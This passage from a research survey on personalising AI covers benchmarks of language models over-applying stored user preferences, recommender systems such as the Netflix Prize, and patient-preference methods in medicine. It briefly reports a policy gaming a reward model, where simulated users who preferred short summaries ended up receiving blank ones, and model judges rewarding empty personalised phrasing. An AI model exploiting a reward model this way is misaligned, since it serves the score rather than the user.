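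In simulations of a robot arm carrying blocks, cups and utensils, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes the questions used to learn the features, and each method received the same number of those. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a task instead of one.

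Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp the utensil is. Six described roughly the same rule, and the other six described five variants of it. The effect of context is therefore partly shared and partly personal, like the preferences themselves. This suggests that a robot could start from the common rule and adjust it for each owner.

The method needs features that people can name, and these are harder to name for text than for distances. It also assumes that a person's priorities are stable. The researcher with two co-authors meets this assumption if her real aim is to avoid quarrels, but a model whose only features are "classical" and "computational" cannot represent that aim.

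### Do models know when a preference applies?

Over-personalisation means applying a user's known preference where it doesn't belong. In one example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user refuses to see tribute bands, and the assistant cites this rule when recommending a restaurant for an anniversary. In another, a patient who urgently needs a dermatologist insists on private one-to-one appointments and would like a woman "if possible", and the error is to make the doctor's sex the main criterion. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also includes fatigue, where a system keeps returning to a preference it has already served. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replies that answer a neutral factual question with a personal advice guide.

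The tests below mostly examine language models that write answers using stored preferences, but the same judgement is needed to score answers.

The example of the two co-authors comes from *CUPID*, a set of 756 simulated histories. For each history, a model is given eight earlier conversations and a new request, and must infer what the user will want this time. Of the ten models Kim and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. About 49% of what it inferred was right, and it recovered 65% of what the user wanted.

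When the models received only the conversations that shared the new request's context, their combined scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points, which supports using retrieval. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from using preferences that belonged to a different context. Models did well when a user's preference had changed over time, apparently because they give more weight to recent conversations, which usually contain the current preference.

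*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) examines whether an assistant, given a request and one stored preference, should ignore the preference, use it as a supplement or let it dominate the answer. For example, the assistant should ignore a user's taste for strong rhythms when the user asks for music to fall asleep to. When ignoring the preference was the right answer, people chose it 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose it this rarely even though their prompt included an instruction to consider whether each preference applied.

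Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures support this only weakly, because Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, had the lowest score.

In March 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested written messages by combining ten user profiles with 39 formal tasks, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to an official. Human annotators decided which preferences suited each task, excluding debatable cases. The last column shows results, reported for four models, when the prompt told the model to leave out unsuitable preferences.

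| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 83% | 85% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 74% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 68% | – |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 86% | 60% | – |
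| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 58% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% | – |

One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Forgetting wasn't the cause, since every model could recall all the stored preferences when asked.

Yoon and colleagues argue that models raise or lower personalisation as a whole, so models that apply more suitable preferences also apply more unsuitable ones. This fits Mistral 7B, which applied few of either, but not the top four models, which applied almost equal shares of suitable preferences but differed by 45 points on unsuitable ones. The instruction also removed most of the errors for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while reducing their use of suitable preferences by less than four points. Those two models seem able to distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones but treat stored preferences as orders unless told otherwise.

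### Deciding and writing

Two papers from September 2026 look for the step at which models fail to judge whether a preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide one answer and not the other. The model picks from four prepared replies in one task and writes its own in the other. It succeeds only if it handles both situations correctly.

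Claude Opus 5 was best at picking answers, with 66% of pairs correct, but the answers it wrote suited both situations in only 9% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash was best at writing answers, at 18%. Grok 4.6 was worst at both tasks, with 24% for picking and 4% for writing. Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 54–60% for picking and 6–18% for writing. Across all eight models, 71–92% of the written pairs used the preference in both situations.

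In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Some coffee drinkers would agree with that advice, so the scoring is strict. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each possible situation, though a real user might find such an answer useful. Language models wrote the situations and judged the written answers.

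In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) separate three steps: identifying whether a preference applies, deciding whether to apply it, and writing an answer that follows the decision. They studied Ministral-3 (8B and 14B), Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using data from Yoon et al. and Feng et al.

Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in the formal tasks when asked only to decide, but when asked to write, it used them so freely that a judge scored the leakage at 9.4 out of 10. The knowledge was still present as the models prepared to write, since simple classifiers could read the right decision from their internal states.

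To find out what had changed, Jang and colleagues measured each decision with the score

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

Telling a model that it would have to answer afterwards raised this score by 0.3 to 5.2 on average, for both suitable and unsuitable preferences, before the model had written anything. Telling it to output a fixed phrase instead had no such effect. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, so the request to answer had mainly moved the cutoff.

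This suggests using a separate call to decide which preferences suit the task, then passing that decision to the model that writes. On the formal tasks, this cut Gemma-4-31B's leakage from 9.4 to 1.1, and the model still followed suitable preferences as strongly as before. On the data from Feng and colleagues, leakage across the four models stayed between 4.5 and 6.2. The method resembles context-aware preference modelling, since both first determine what the situation requires.

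The low scores in the January study may partly reflect the answer options it offered. On a translated part of the same data, the four models rejected between 66% and 81% of irrelevant preferences when choosing between "apply" and "suppress". GPT-5's 12% came from a test with three options, one of which was to call the preference a supplement. The two tests also differed in models, language and number of preferences.

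### A study with real users' conversations

Most of these results rely on invented users and language-model judges. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) instead used conversations from 50 real users in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and asked people to judge each of three stages.

In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted lasting attributes, such as "is a Java developer", from each user's conversations. Three annotators judged 1,983 of these attributes, including some from simulated users in other datasets. The share they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for simulated ones. More than half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Others mistook details of the task for facts about the user,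 such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgements caught most of these errors. In a trial with 250 attributes, revising the ones it flagged raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

The second stage was choosing which attributes are relevant to a new prompt. The annotators judged 3,969 combinations of attribute and prompt, and each marked about 20% as relevant. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 40–60%. The models agreed with one another more closely than the annotators did, so adding more models as judges wouldn't have revealed that they were marking too many attributes as relevant.

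The published figures imply that the annotators' majority found about 18% of combinations relevant. A system that always ignored what it knew about the user would therefore have matched the majority about 82% of the time, compared with 53–72% for the five models. Accuracy alone is a poor goal, because such a system would never personalise anything. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the annotators' judgements raised its accuracy from 53% to 87%, and the share of its selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%.

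In the third stage, *writing the answer*, the five models received only attributes that a majority of the annotators had marked as relevant, which removed errors from the earlier stages. The annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a five-point scale, and rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above the neutral point, while personalisation made the answers of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B slightly worse.

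As judges, the models rated personalised answers more highly than the human annotators did. Several scored answers higher for phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The models that used such phrases most often in their own answers also tended to raise their scores the most for them.

Zhang, Liu and August then trained reward models on the annotators' ratings, starting from three small networks. The models' predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. Much of the difficulty comes from disagreement among the annotators, whose own ratings correlated at 0.325 with one another. If the models were predicting the average rating of three such annotators, a fourth annotator would reach a correlation of roughly 0.44 and a perfect model roughly 0.77. On that assumption, the reward models predicted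 the ratings less well than another annotator would, but the shortfall is smaller than a correlation of 0.3 suggests.

The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers. They could say whether a reference to someone's job seemed pointless, but not whether that person would have welcomed it. Averaging their ratings produces a shared reward model of what annotators think suits other people, which may be a reasonable guide for court letters. Modelling the preferences of the researcher with two co-authors would require her own ratings.

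## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts that each user sees, have collected users' ratings for decades, and in far larger numbers than any chatbot study. The best-studied collection comes from the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, report an average of 208 ratings per user and 5,600 per film. In contrast, the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and almost every pair of responses had only one judge.

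### Matrix factorisation

The standard method of the Netflix Prize years was matrix factorisation, which predicts user u's rating of film i as

rating = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far the film's ratings are above or below that average, and b_u is how far the user's ratings are above or below it. In Koren and Bell's example, μ is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 below average, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before considering his tastes.

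The last term adds those tastes by multiplying the film's features, q_i, by the user's weights on them, p_u, as a low-rank reward model does. If *Titanic* scores 1 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle, and Joe's weights are −0.6 and 0.4, the term comes to −0.4 and the prediction drops to 3.5. As with those models, the system has to learn the features from the data. One feature might measure comedy against drama.

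A form of partial pooling gives simple estimates of the two offsets. For a film with n ratings, Koren and Bell add up the ratings' deviations from μ and divide by n + 25 instead of n. For a user with n ratings, they divide by n + 10. The added constant is the crossover σ²/τ² in the pooling sketch, so a film's own ratings outweigh the overall average once there are more than 25 of them, and a user's once there are more than 10. At 208 ratings, a user's own data get 95% of the weight. But b_u is a single number for how generously the user rates, and learning dozens of taste weights takes more data.

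### How much of a rating is personal taste

Entrants competed on root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap in stars between predicted and actual ratings. Comparing a method's squared RMSE with that of always predicting the overall average gives the share of variance the method explains. The RMSEs in the table come from lecture slides by Althoff (2021) and two papers by Koren, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009) and *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. The percentages are calculated from these RMSEs.

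| Prediction based on | RMSE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1.1296 | 0% |
| User's average | 1.0651 | 11% |
| Film's average | 1.0533 | 13% |
| User and film averages together | 0.9799 | 25% |
| The same, adjusted for changes over time and each user's rating scale | 0.9555 | 28% |
| The same, adjusted for how many films the user rated that day | 0.9278 | 33% |
| Best single matrix factorisation model | 0.8762 | 40% |
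| Winning entry, a blend of hundreds of models | 0.8554 | 43% |

Averages and their adjustments therefore explain about 33% of the variance, personal taste adds about 10 percentage points, and 57% remains unexplained. The model that uses only averages and adjustments has no term for a user's taste for particular kinds of film, yet it predicted ratings more accurately than Cinematch, Netflix's recommender at the time, which had an RMSE of 0.9514. Koren notes that such a model can't personalise recommendations, however accurate it is.

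These figures understate the role of taste in two ways. First, a user's average helps to predict star ratings but not to choose a film, because it moves all of that user's predictions up or down by the same amount. For the same reason, it cancels out in a comparison between two responses. Ranking depends on the film's reputation and the user's taste, which account for about 13 and 10 points respectively.

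The other concerns the adjustment for how many films a user rated that day. Koren's explanation is that people who rate many films at once, long after watching them, mostly recall the ones they felt strongly about. Fans of a popular film remember it and its detractors forget it, so its ratings are higher on such days. The daily count is therefore a clue to who is rating the film. Once a model includes taste, adding the count lowers the RMSE only from about 0.881 to 0.878. If the adjustment's gain were counted as taste instead, taste's share would rise to about 14 points and the averages' share would fall to 28%.

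The unexplained 57% doesn't set a firm limit on personalisation either. Some of it must be inconsistency. A user's ratings from the same day tend to cluster around a single value, perhaps because of mood, because one rating influences the next, or because someone else in the household is using the account. But customers rated each film only once, so the data can't separate noise from tastes that the models failed to learn. Customers also chose which films to rate and presumably avoided many they would have disliked, so ratings of randomly chosen films might show larger differences in taste.

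Koren found that knowing when a user gave a rating improved predictions more than describing taste in finer detail. A time-aware model with 10 features per film was more accurate than an ordinary one with 200. But discounting old ratings made predictions worse. A rating from five years ago may be a poor guide to what a user wants now, but two ratings from the same week five years ago still help to show which films appeal to the same people. Koren instead kept all the data in one model and let each user's offset and weights vary over time.

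### Three ways to add context

Time is only one kind of context. *Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues, 2011) cites a comparison of about 150 definitions of "context" from different fields, which concluded that a unifying definition would be hard to find. Researchers have had more success classifying the ways a recommender can use context. Suppose a user watches thrillers alone on weeknights and cartoons with her children on Saturdays. A service can use the day of the week in three ways.

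*Filtering first* means fitting an ordinary recommender to Saturday ratings alone. Any existing method will work, but most of the data go unused. If the user gave an eighth of their 208 ratings on Saturdays, 26 remain.

*Adjusting afterwards* means ranking films as usual and then removing the thrillers from Saturday's list. The recommender learns from all the ratings, but someone has to supply the adjustment, and it can only remove or reorder films already in the ordinary ranking.

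*Modelling context directly* makes the day an input, so the predicted rating depends on user, film and context together. The model can then learn how much Saturdays matter and for whom, but it has more parameters to estimate.

In experiments comparing the three approaches, no method has been best in every case. The results depend on the task, the data and how finely the contexts are divided, although some methods that model context directly have been dependable. Among the language-model methods described earlier, retrieving a user's choices on similar prompts is a way of filtering first, and context-aware preference modelling is an example of modelling context directly.

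An obvious context can also turn out not to matter. Koren gave films and users separate offsets for seasons and for weekends, but this did not significantly improve accuracy on the Netflix data.

#### Shared and domain-specific weights

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows adverts in many places, or domains, where people behave differently, so, like developers of reward models, it had to choose between pooled and separate models. *One Model to Serve All* (2021) describes a compromise called STAR, which has a central network shared by all domains and a smaller adjustment for each.

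STAR multiplies each weight in the central network by a domain-specific multiplier. If a shared weight is 0.8 and a domain's multiplier is 1.5, that domain uses 1.2. A multiplier of 1 leaves the shared weight unchanged, so a domain needs to depart from the common model only where its data support a difference. STAR trains the central network on data from every domain, and trains each domain's multipliers only on that domain's data.

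Alibaba has used STAR in its display advertising since late 2020 and reports an 8.0% higher click-through rate and 6.0% more revenue per thousand adverts shown. STAR also changed other parts of the network, so sharing weights in this way may not account for the whole gain. It is still an example of such a compromise in a working service. Its domains are situations rather than people, and each one generates far more data than an individual user could.

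### One network that reads each user's history

Matrix factorisation stores a list of weights for every user, whereas a newer design computes the weights from the user's history when needed. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a network with this design to model the viewing of two million American Netflix users across about 7,000 titles.

The network learns a list of features for each title, as matrix factorisation does. To estimate a user's current tastes, it takes the titles they have watched, in order, and passes each title's features through a small network, which outputs a transformed list of features and an attention score. It then averages the transformed lists using these scores and passes the result through another small network to get the user's weights. Watching a sports film tonight will therefore slightly change a user's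 weights tomorrow. The number of parameters grows with the number of titles but not with the number of users, and two people with identical histories get identical predictions.

Zielnicki and colleagues used this network to study the effect of recommendations rather than to make them. In the network, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal, so they could simulate what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender with a simpler one.

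| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which rises when a few hits dominate. The popularity list, the closest equivalent to a shared reward model, kept only a quarter of the current recommender's advantage over random selection, while matrix factorisation kept three-quarters.

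These are simulations, so their value depends on how well the network predicts viewers' reactions. To check its predictions, Netflix ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, showing some kinds of title more often and others less. The network's predictions of which titles would gain or lose viewers correlated with the results at 0.86. The simulation also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a better one might have come closer to the current system.

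A test on live users shows a much smaller effect, because it measures a much smaller change. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of days with any viewing by 0.21%. They included changes to the network's structure, new weights on different user actions and specialised rankers for particular parts of the interface, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using each user's history.

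In the experiment, better personalisation moved both recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards other titles in the more popular half. The less popular half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests popular titles whenever it has too little evidence that a user would prefer something else. This is partial pooling again, with popularity in place of the average. Better algorithms need less evidence to recommend less popular titles, but there is still too little evidence about the least popular ones.

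### When choices mislead

All these systems learn from people's behaviour, which depends on more than what they want. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely users were to watch a title that Netflix had recommended to them with how likely an average user would be to watch it without a recommendation. The recommender's selection of people who were more likely to watch the title anyway accounted for 51% of the difference. Its selection of people whom a recommendation would sway more than most accounted for another 42%, and the effect that a recommendation has on anybody accounted for 7%. Counting every such viewing as a success would therefore overstate the recommender's effect.

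The design of the rating buttons also affects how people rate. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) studied a music discovery service that began making users wait before they could choose "dislike", "like" or "super-like". Users became pickier and their rating habits differed less from one another, so some of the apparent variety between users had come from how they used the buttons. Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a generous rater and a harsh one can still agree on which of two songs is better.

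Comparisons also have a weakness, because the other options on display can change the result. In *Pacos*, Li and Zhao (2023) asked 647 people to choose between sellers of the same bathroom scale, described by price and reputation. With one set of competitors, 45% chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4. With another set, the shares were 25% and 53%. Seller 3's lead in the first set is small enough to be chance, but the shift between the two sets is too large to be. The Bradley–Terry model, when extended to more than two options, assumes that the ratio between two options' shares doesn't depend on the other options. Here the ratio of seller 3's share to seller 4's fell from 1.13 to 0.47, which in a reward model would change the difference between their scores from 0.12 to −0.75. Datasets in which people pick the best of four responses could have the same problem.

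People may not want what they choose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. The platform in their model tries to serve the user but observes only how much the user consumes.

A hypothetical example illustrates how this goes wrong. Suppose that, on reflection, a user values the first post in a session at 5 points and subtracts 1 point for the time lost to each further post. After each post, the user impulsively keeps scrolling with probability p and otherwise stops. The average session then lasts 1/(1 − p) posts.

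| Chance of scrolling on, p | Average posts per session | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions more than double in length while their value falls by three-quarters. At 0.9, a user who stops to think deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts both long sessions that bring little benefit and engagement that climbs steadily until users suddenly quit. Engagement can also rise because the posts have improved, and usage figures alone don't distinguish the two causes. More data about each user wouldn't help, since a personalised model would learn that user's impulses more precisely.

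Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked users about tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for them and about tweets they would have seen in reverse chronological order. The engagement ranking showed more angry tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it had chosen. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Stated preferences are therefore a useful check on behaviour but an imperfect target.

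In the milder case of the Netflix experiment, subscribers with the improved recommender watched 1.3% more titles either in full or for at least 30 minutes, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. Both measures fell slightly as a share of the titles they started. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to start some extra titles that they cared less about. Chatbots trained on their users' ratings could likewise learn to win approval in the moment.

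### What carries over to language models

The modelling methods used in recommender systems, from the low-rank formula to networks that read a user's history, carry over most directly to reward models, as does the danger of mistaking behaviour for preference.

Generated responses seldom recur, unlike the films in recommender data. Thousands of people rate the same film, so a recommender can learn its features from the ratings without any information about its plot. With Koren and Bell's constant of 25, a film's own ratings get over 99% of the weight after 5,600 ratings but only 4% after one. A response that a chatbot writes once, for one person, stays at 4%, so its score has to come almost entirely from its text.

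A recommender can't use features learned from viewing to score a new title that nobody has watched, so Zielnicki and colleagues built a second version of their network that uses features derived from human tags, cast and genre. It explained 65% of the variation in the test of shifting viewers, compared with 73% for the first version. The learned features did better only when the training data included about 30% of the two million users, or about 600,000 people. No public dataset of chatbot preferences includes close to that many people. For now, this favours methods that start from a language model's existing knowledge of text and learn only a few weights for each user.

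A recommender also chooses from a fixed catalogue, which limits the harm from a wrong score to, at worst, recommending a bad film. A language model trained against a reward model can write text unlike anything in the comparison data. For example, simulated users who preferred short summaries ended up receiving blank ones.

Finally, a chatbot usually has a request to work from, unlike a film service's home page. Netflix has to guess what a user wants this evening from history alone, so its recommendations suffer if everyone gets the same list. A chatbot user who asks for a short, formal letter to a landlord has already put much of the context in the prompt. The 12% loss from popularity ranking is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot would lose by using a shared reward model. The chatbot's loss should be closest to 12% when requests are vague and tastes differ widely, as when someone asks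 for a story or something to cook.

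## Evidence from healthcare decision support

A treatment decision is preference-sensitive when the medical evidence doesn't settle it and the right choice depends on what the patient cares about. Two patients with the same diagnosis and prognosis can choose differently without either making a mistake. Researchers who study such decisions separate how likely each outcome is from how much it matters to the patient, whereas a reward model combines the two in a single score.

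### Shared risks and personal values

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets blood clots form in the heart, which raises the risk of a stroke. For many years the usual choice was between warfarin and aspirin. Warfarin prevents more strokes, but it causes serious bleeding more often and requires regular blood tests.

Suppose Ruth and Tom are both 75 and face the same risks over the next ten years. On aspirin, each has a 20% chance of a stroke and a 5% chance of a major bleed. On warfarin, both chances are 10%. Counting ten years in good health as 100 points, Ruth and Tom say how many points each outcome would cost them. (All these numbers are invented.)

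| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a stroke | 60 | 40 |
| Loss from a major bleed | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from ten years of taking warfarin | 1 | 5 |
| Expected loss on aspirin | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Expected loss on warfarin | 8 | 10 |

Ruth's expected loss on warfarin is 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 8 points. She should take warfarin and Tom should take aspirin, although they agree about every risk.

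Doctors should estimate risk the same way for Ruth and Tom. Tom's dislike of blood tests doesn't affect his chance of a stroke, and doctors can't work out that chance from his history alone, so they estimate it from data on thousands of people. The estimate can still depend on medical facts such as age or an earlier stroke. Other patients' answers can provide a first guess at Tom's losses, but he is the authority on how much he minds the tests.

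Health services often use shared values as well. To compare treatments, they count quality-adjusted life years, which are years lived multiplied by a quality score. A score of 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as death. Many of these scores come from EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Its five-level version distinguishes 3,125 states of health, and a value set gives each one a score based on surveys of the general public. A state gets the same score whoever is in it, so a value set works like a shared reward model.

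That suits a decision made once for everybody, such as whether a health service should pay for a drug, but it suits Tom less well. Averaging his losses with Ruth's gives 50, 10 and 3 points, so the expected loss is 10.5 on aspirin and 9 on warfarin. Both would get warfarin, and Tom would be 1.5 points worse off by his own values.

The mean can also misrepresent the typical patient. *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes* reports interviews with 57 patients using the standard gamble, in which people choose between living in a given state of health and taking a gamble that would either cure or kill them. A score of 0.95 means someone would accept up to a 5% chance of death to escape the state. Taking warfarin under a family doctor's care had a median score of 0.986 but a mean of 0.948, because some patients disliked it far more than most. A severe stroke had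 a median of 0 and a mean of 0.189.

If we count only one year and ignore bleeding, warfarin would have to prevent about 1.4 severe strokes per 100 patients to be worth taking at the median scores, and about 6.4 at the mean scores. Counting later years would lower both figures, since the effects of a stroke last, but the gap between them would remain. The researchers recommend the scores for analysing groups but urge caution with individual patients.

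### Patients' values and the guidelines

Protheroe and colleagues compared patients' own values with official advice in *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation* (2000). They randomly selected 260 patients aged 70 to 85 from eight general practices in Avon, in south-west England. Of the 195 who were eligible, 97 completed the exercise. For each of these 97, they used a decision tree to combine the probabilities of the possible outcomes with the patient's own valuations of those outcomes, much as in the table for Ruth and Tom.

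The analysis favoured warfarin for 59 of the 97 patients (61%), considerably fewer than doctors following the guidelines would have treated. The analysis and the guidelines agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.25 or less, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Actual prescriptions matched patients' values no better. Of the 38 patients whose values went against warfarin, 17 were taking it, and of the 59 whose values favoured it, 28 were not. (The published abstract has the 38 patients the wrong way round, as the totals show.) Treatment matched the analysis for 52 of the 97 patients (54%). Assigning the same number of prescriptions at random would have matched it for about 50%.

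Some of this disagreement may come from errors in measuring the patients' values. The standard gamble is hard to answer, and a patient interviewed again might give different scores. The decision tree calculates which option a patient should prefer given those scores, but the patient might not choose that option. Half of the eligible patients didn't take part, and those who did may have been unusually comfortable with numbers.

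Studies using other methods found a similar spread. *Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients. Some used decision analysis, while others used decision aids or varied the risks until the patient changed their mind. In six of the eight, fewer patients would have taken warfarin than the guidelines recommended.

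In the review, about half of the patients whose yearly risk of stroke on aspirin was 1% preferred warfarin, so recommending either drug to all of them would go against the preferences of about half. At a risk of 2%, two-thirds preferred warfarin, so even recommending warfarin to everyone would go against the preferences of one patient in three.

Newer anticoagulants don't require the same routine blood tests, so fewer patients face the inconvenience that puts Tom off. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) found that patients in China, Taiwan and South Korea would accept some risk of non-disabling events to lower their risk of death or disability, but still had diverse preferences about how the treatment is given. A value set might therefore serve these patients well on death and disability but badly on how they take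 their medicine. The methods document for NICE's *Atrial fibrillation* (2021), the guideline for England, tells professionals to consider the guideline's recommendations alongside each patient's preferences and values.

### The best treatment for every set of weights

Finding out a patient's values takes time, and the answers may be unreliable. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) presents a method that doesn't need those values in advance. It computes the best treatment for every possible weighting of the outcomes, and the patient and doctor supply the weights when they meet.

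With two outcomes, the reward is

r = (1 − δ) r₀ + δ r₁

where r₀ and r₁ score the outcomes and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second. Lizotte and colleagues illustrate this with four treatments.

| Treatment | Score on first outcome | Score on second outcome | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
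| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Each treatment's reward is linear in δ, so the best available reward is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where the best treatment changes. Treatment D is worse than B on both outcomes, so a doctor need not offer it to any patient. The formula is the same as in a low-rank reward model, but the shared scores here are named medical measurements, which a patient can understand and weigh directly.

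In a chronic illness, the value of the first treatment also depends on which treatment follows if it fails, and the best follow-up depends on δ too. The method therefore works backwards, first finding the best final treatment for every δ, then scoring each earlier treatment by its own expected reward plus the average reward of continuing with the best later treatment at the same δ. When patients fall into a finite number of medical states, the result is again a chain of straight segments, and the method needs to store only the bends. It therefore gives the exact answer for every weighting without testing each one separately.

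Lizotte and colleagues applied a version of this to part of CATIE, an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. The trial assigned patients to a first drug at random and let them switch if it failed to control their symptoms or had unacceptable side effects. The two scores measured how mild a patient's symptoms were at the end of their time in the study and how low their body mass index was, since many of these drugs cause weight gain.

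| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only weight counts | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | olanzapine | ziprasidone | perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second drug, after side effects | olanzapine, or risperidone for milder symptoms | ziprasidone | quetiapine |
| Second drug, after poor symptom control | clozapine | any of olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine, analysed as one option | – |

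When symptoms had been poorly controlled, clozapine remained the best option unless the patient cared strongly about weight. In a further analysis, clozapine was best regardless of how patients balanced symptoms against quality of life, perhaps because the two tend to improve together.

In this approach, called "inverse preference elicitation", a doctor can show the range of weights for which each drug is best, instead of questioning a patient and then announcing a drug. If the patient's weights are near the boundary between two ranges, the two drugs are about equally good, and cost or dosing schedule can decide.

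The trial recorded symptoms, body weight and quality of life separately, so researchers could analyse the results without knowing what the participants preferred. In ordinary preference data, an annotator who picks one of two answers has already weighed the criteria, but the data do not record how much importance they gave each one, so this becomes hidden context.

The method assumes that a patient's values are a weighted sum. It can't represent someone who ignores small weight gains but would refuse any drug that causes a large one, unless an analyst builds that threshold into the score. The list of drugs that are never best also depends on averages estimated from limited data, and a different sample of patients might remove a drug from the list.

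### Patients who can't say what they want

A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia can't supply any weights, so doctors usually ask a relative to act as a surrogate and choose as the patient would have. Relatives find this hard, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites research showing that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor's developers would survey a large population about hypothetical medical situations and record respondents' attitudes, experiences and characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. In reward-model notation,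 this is close to r(x,y,g), where g is the patient's group.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Rid and Wendler, proposed a predictor based on the individual in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The paper opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if a population model predicted that most women like her would not, a language model fine-tuned on S's own writing and past decisions might predict that she would.

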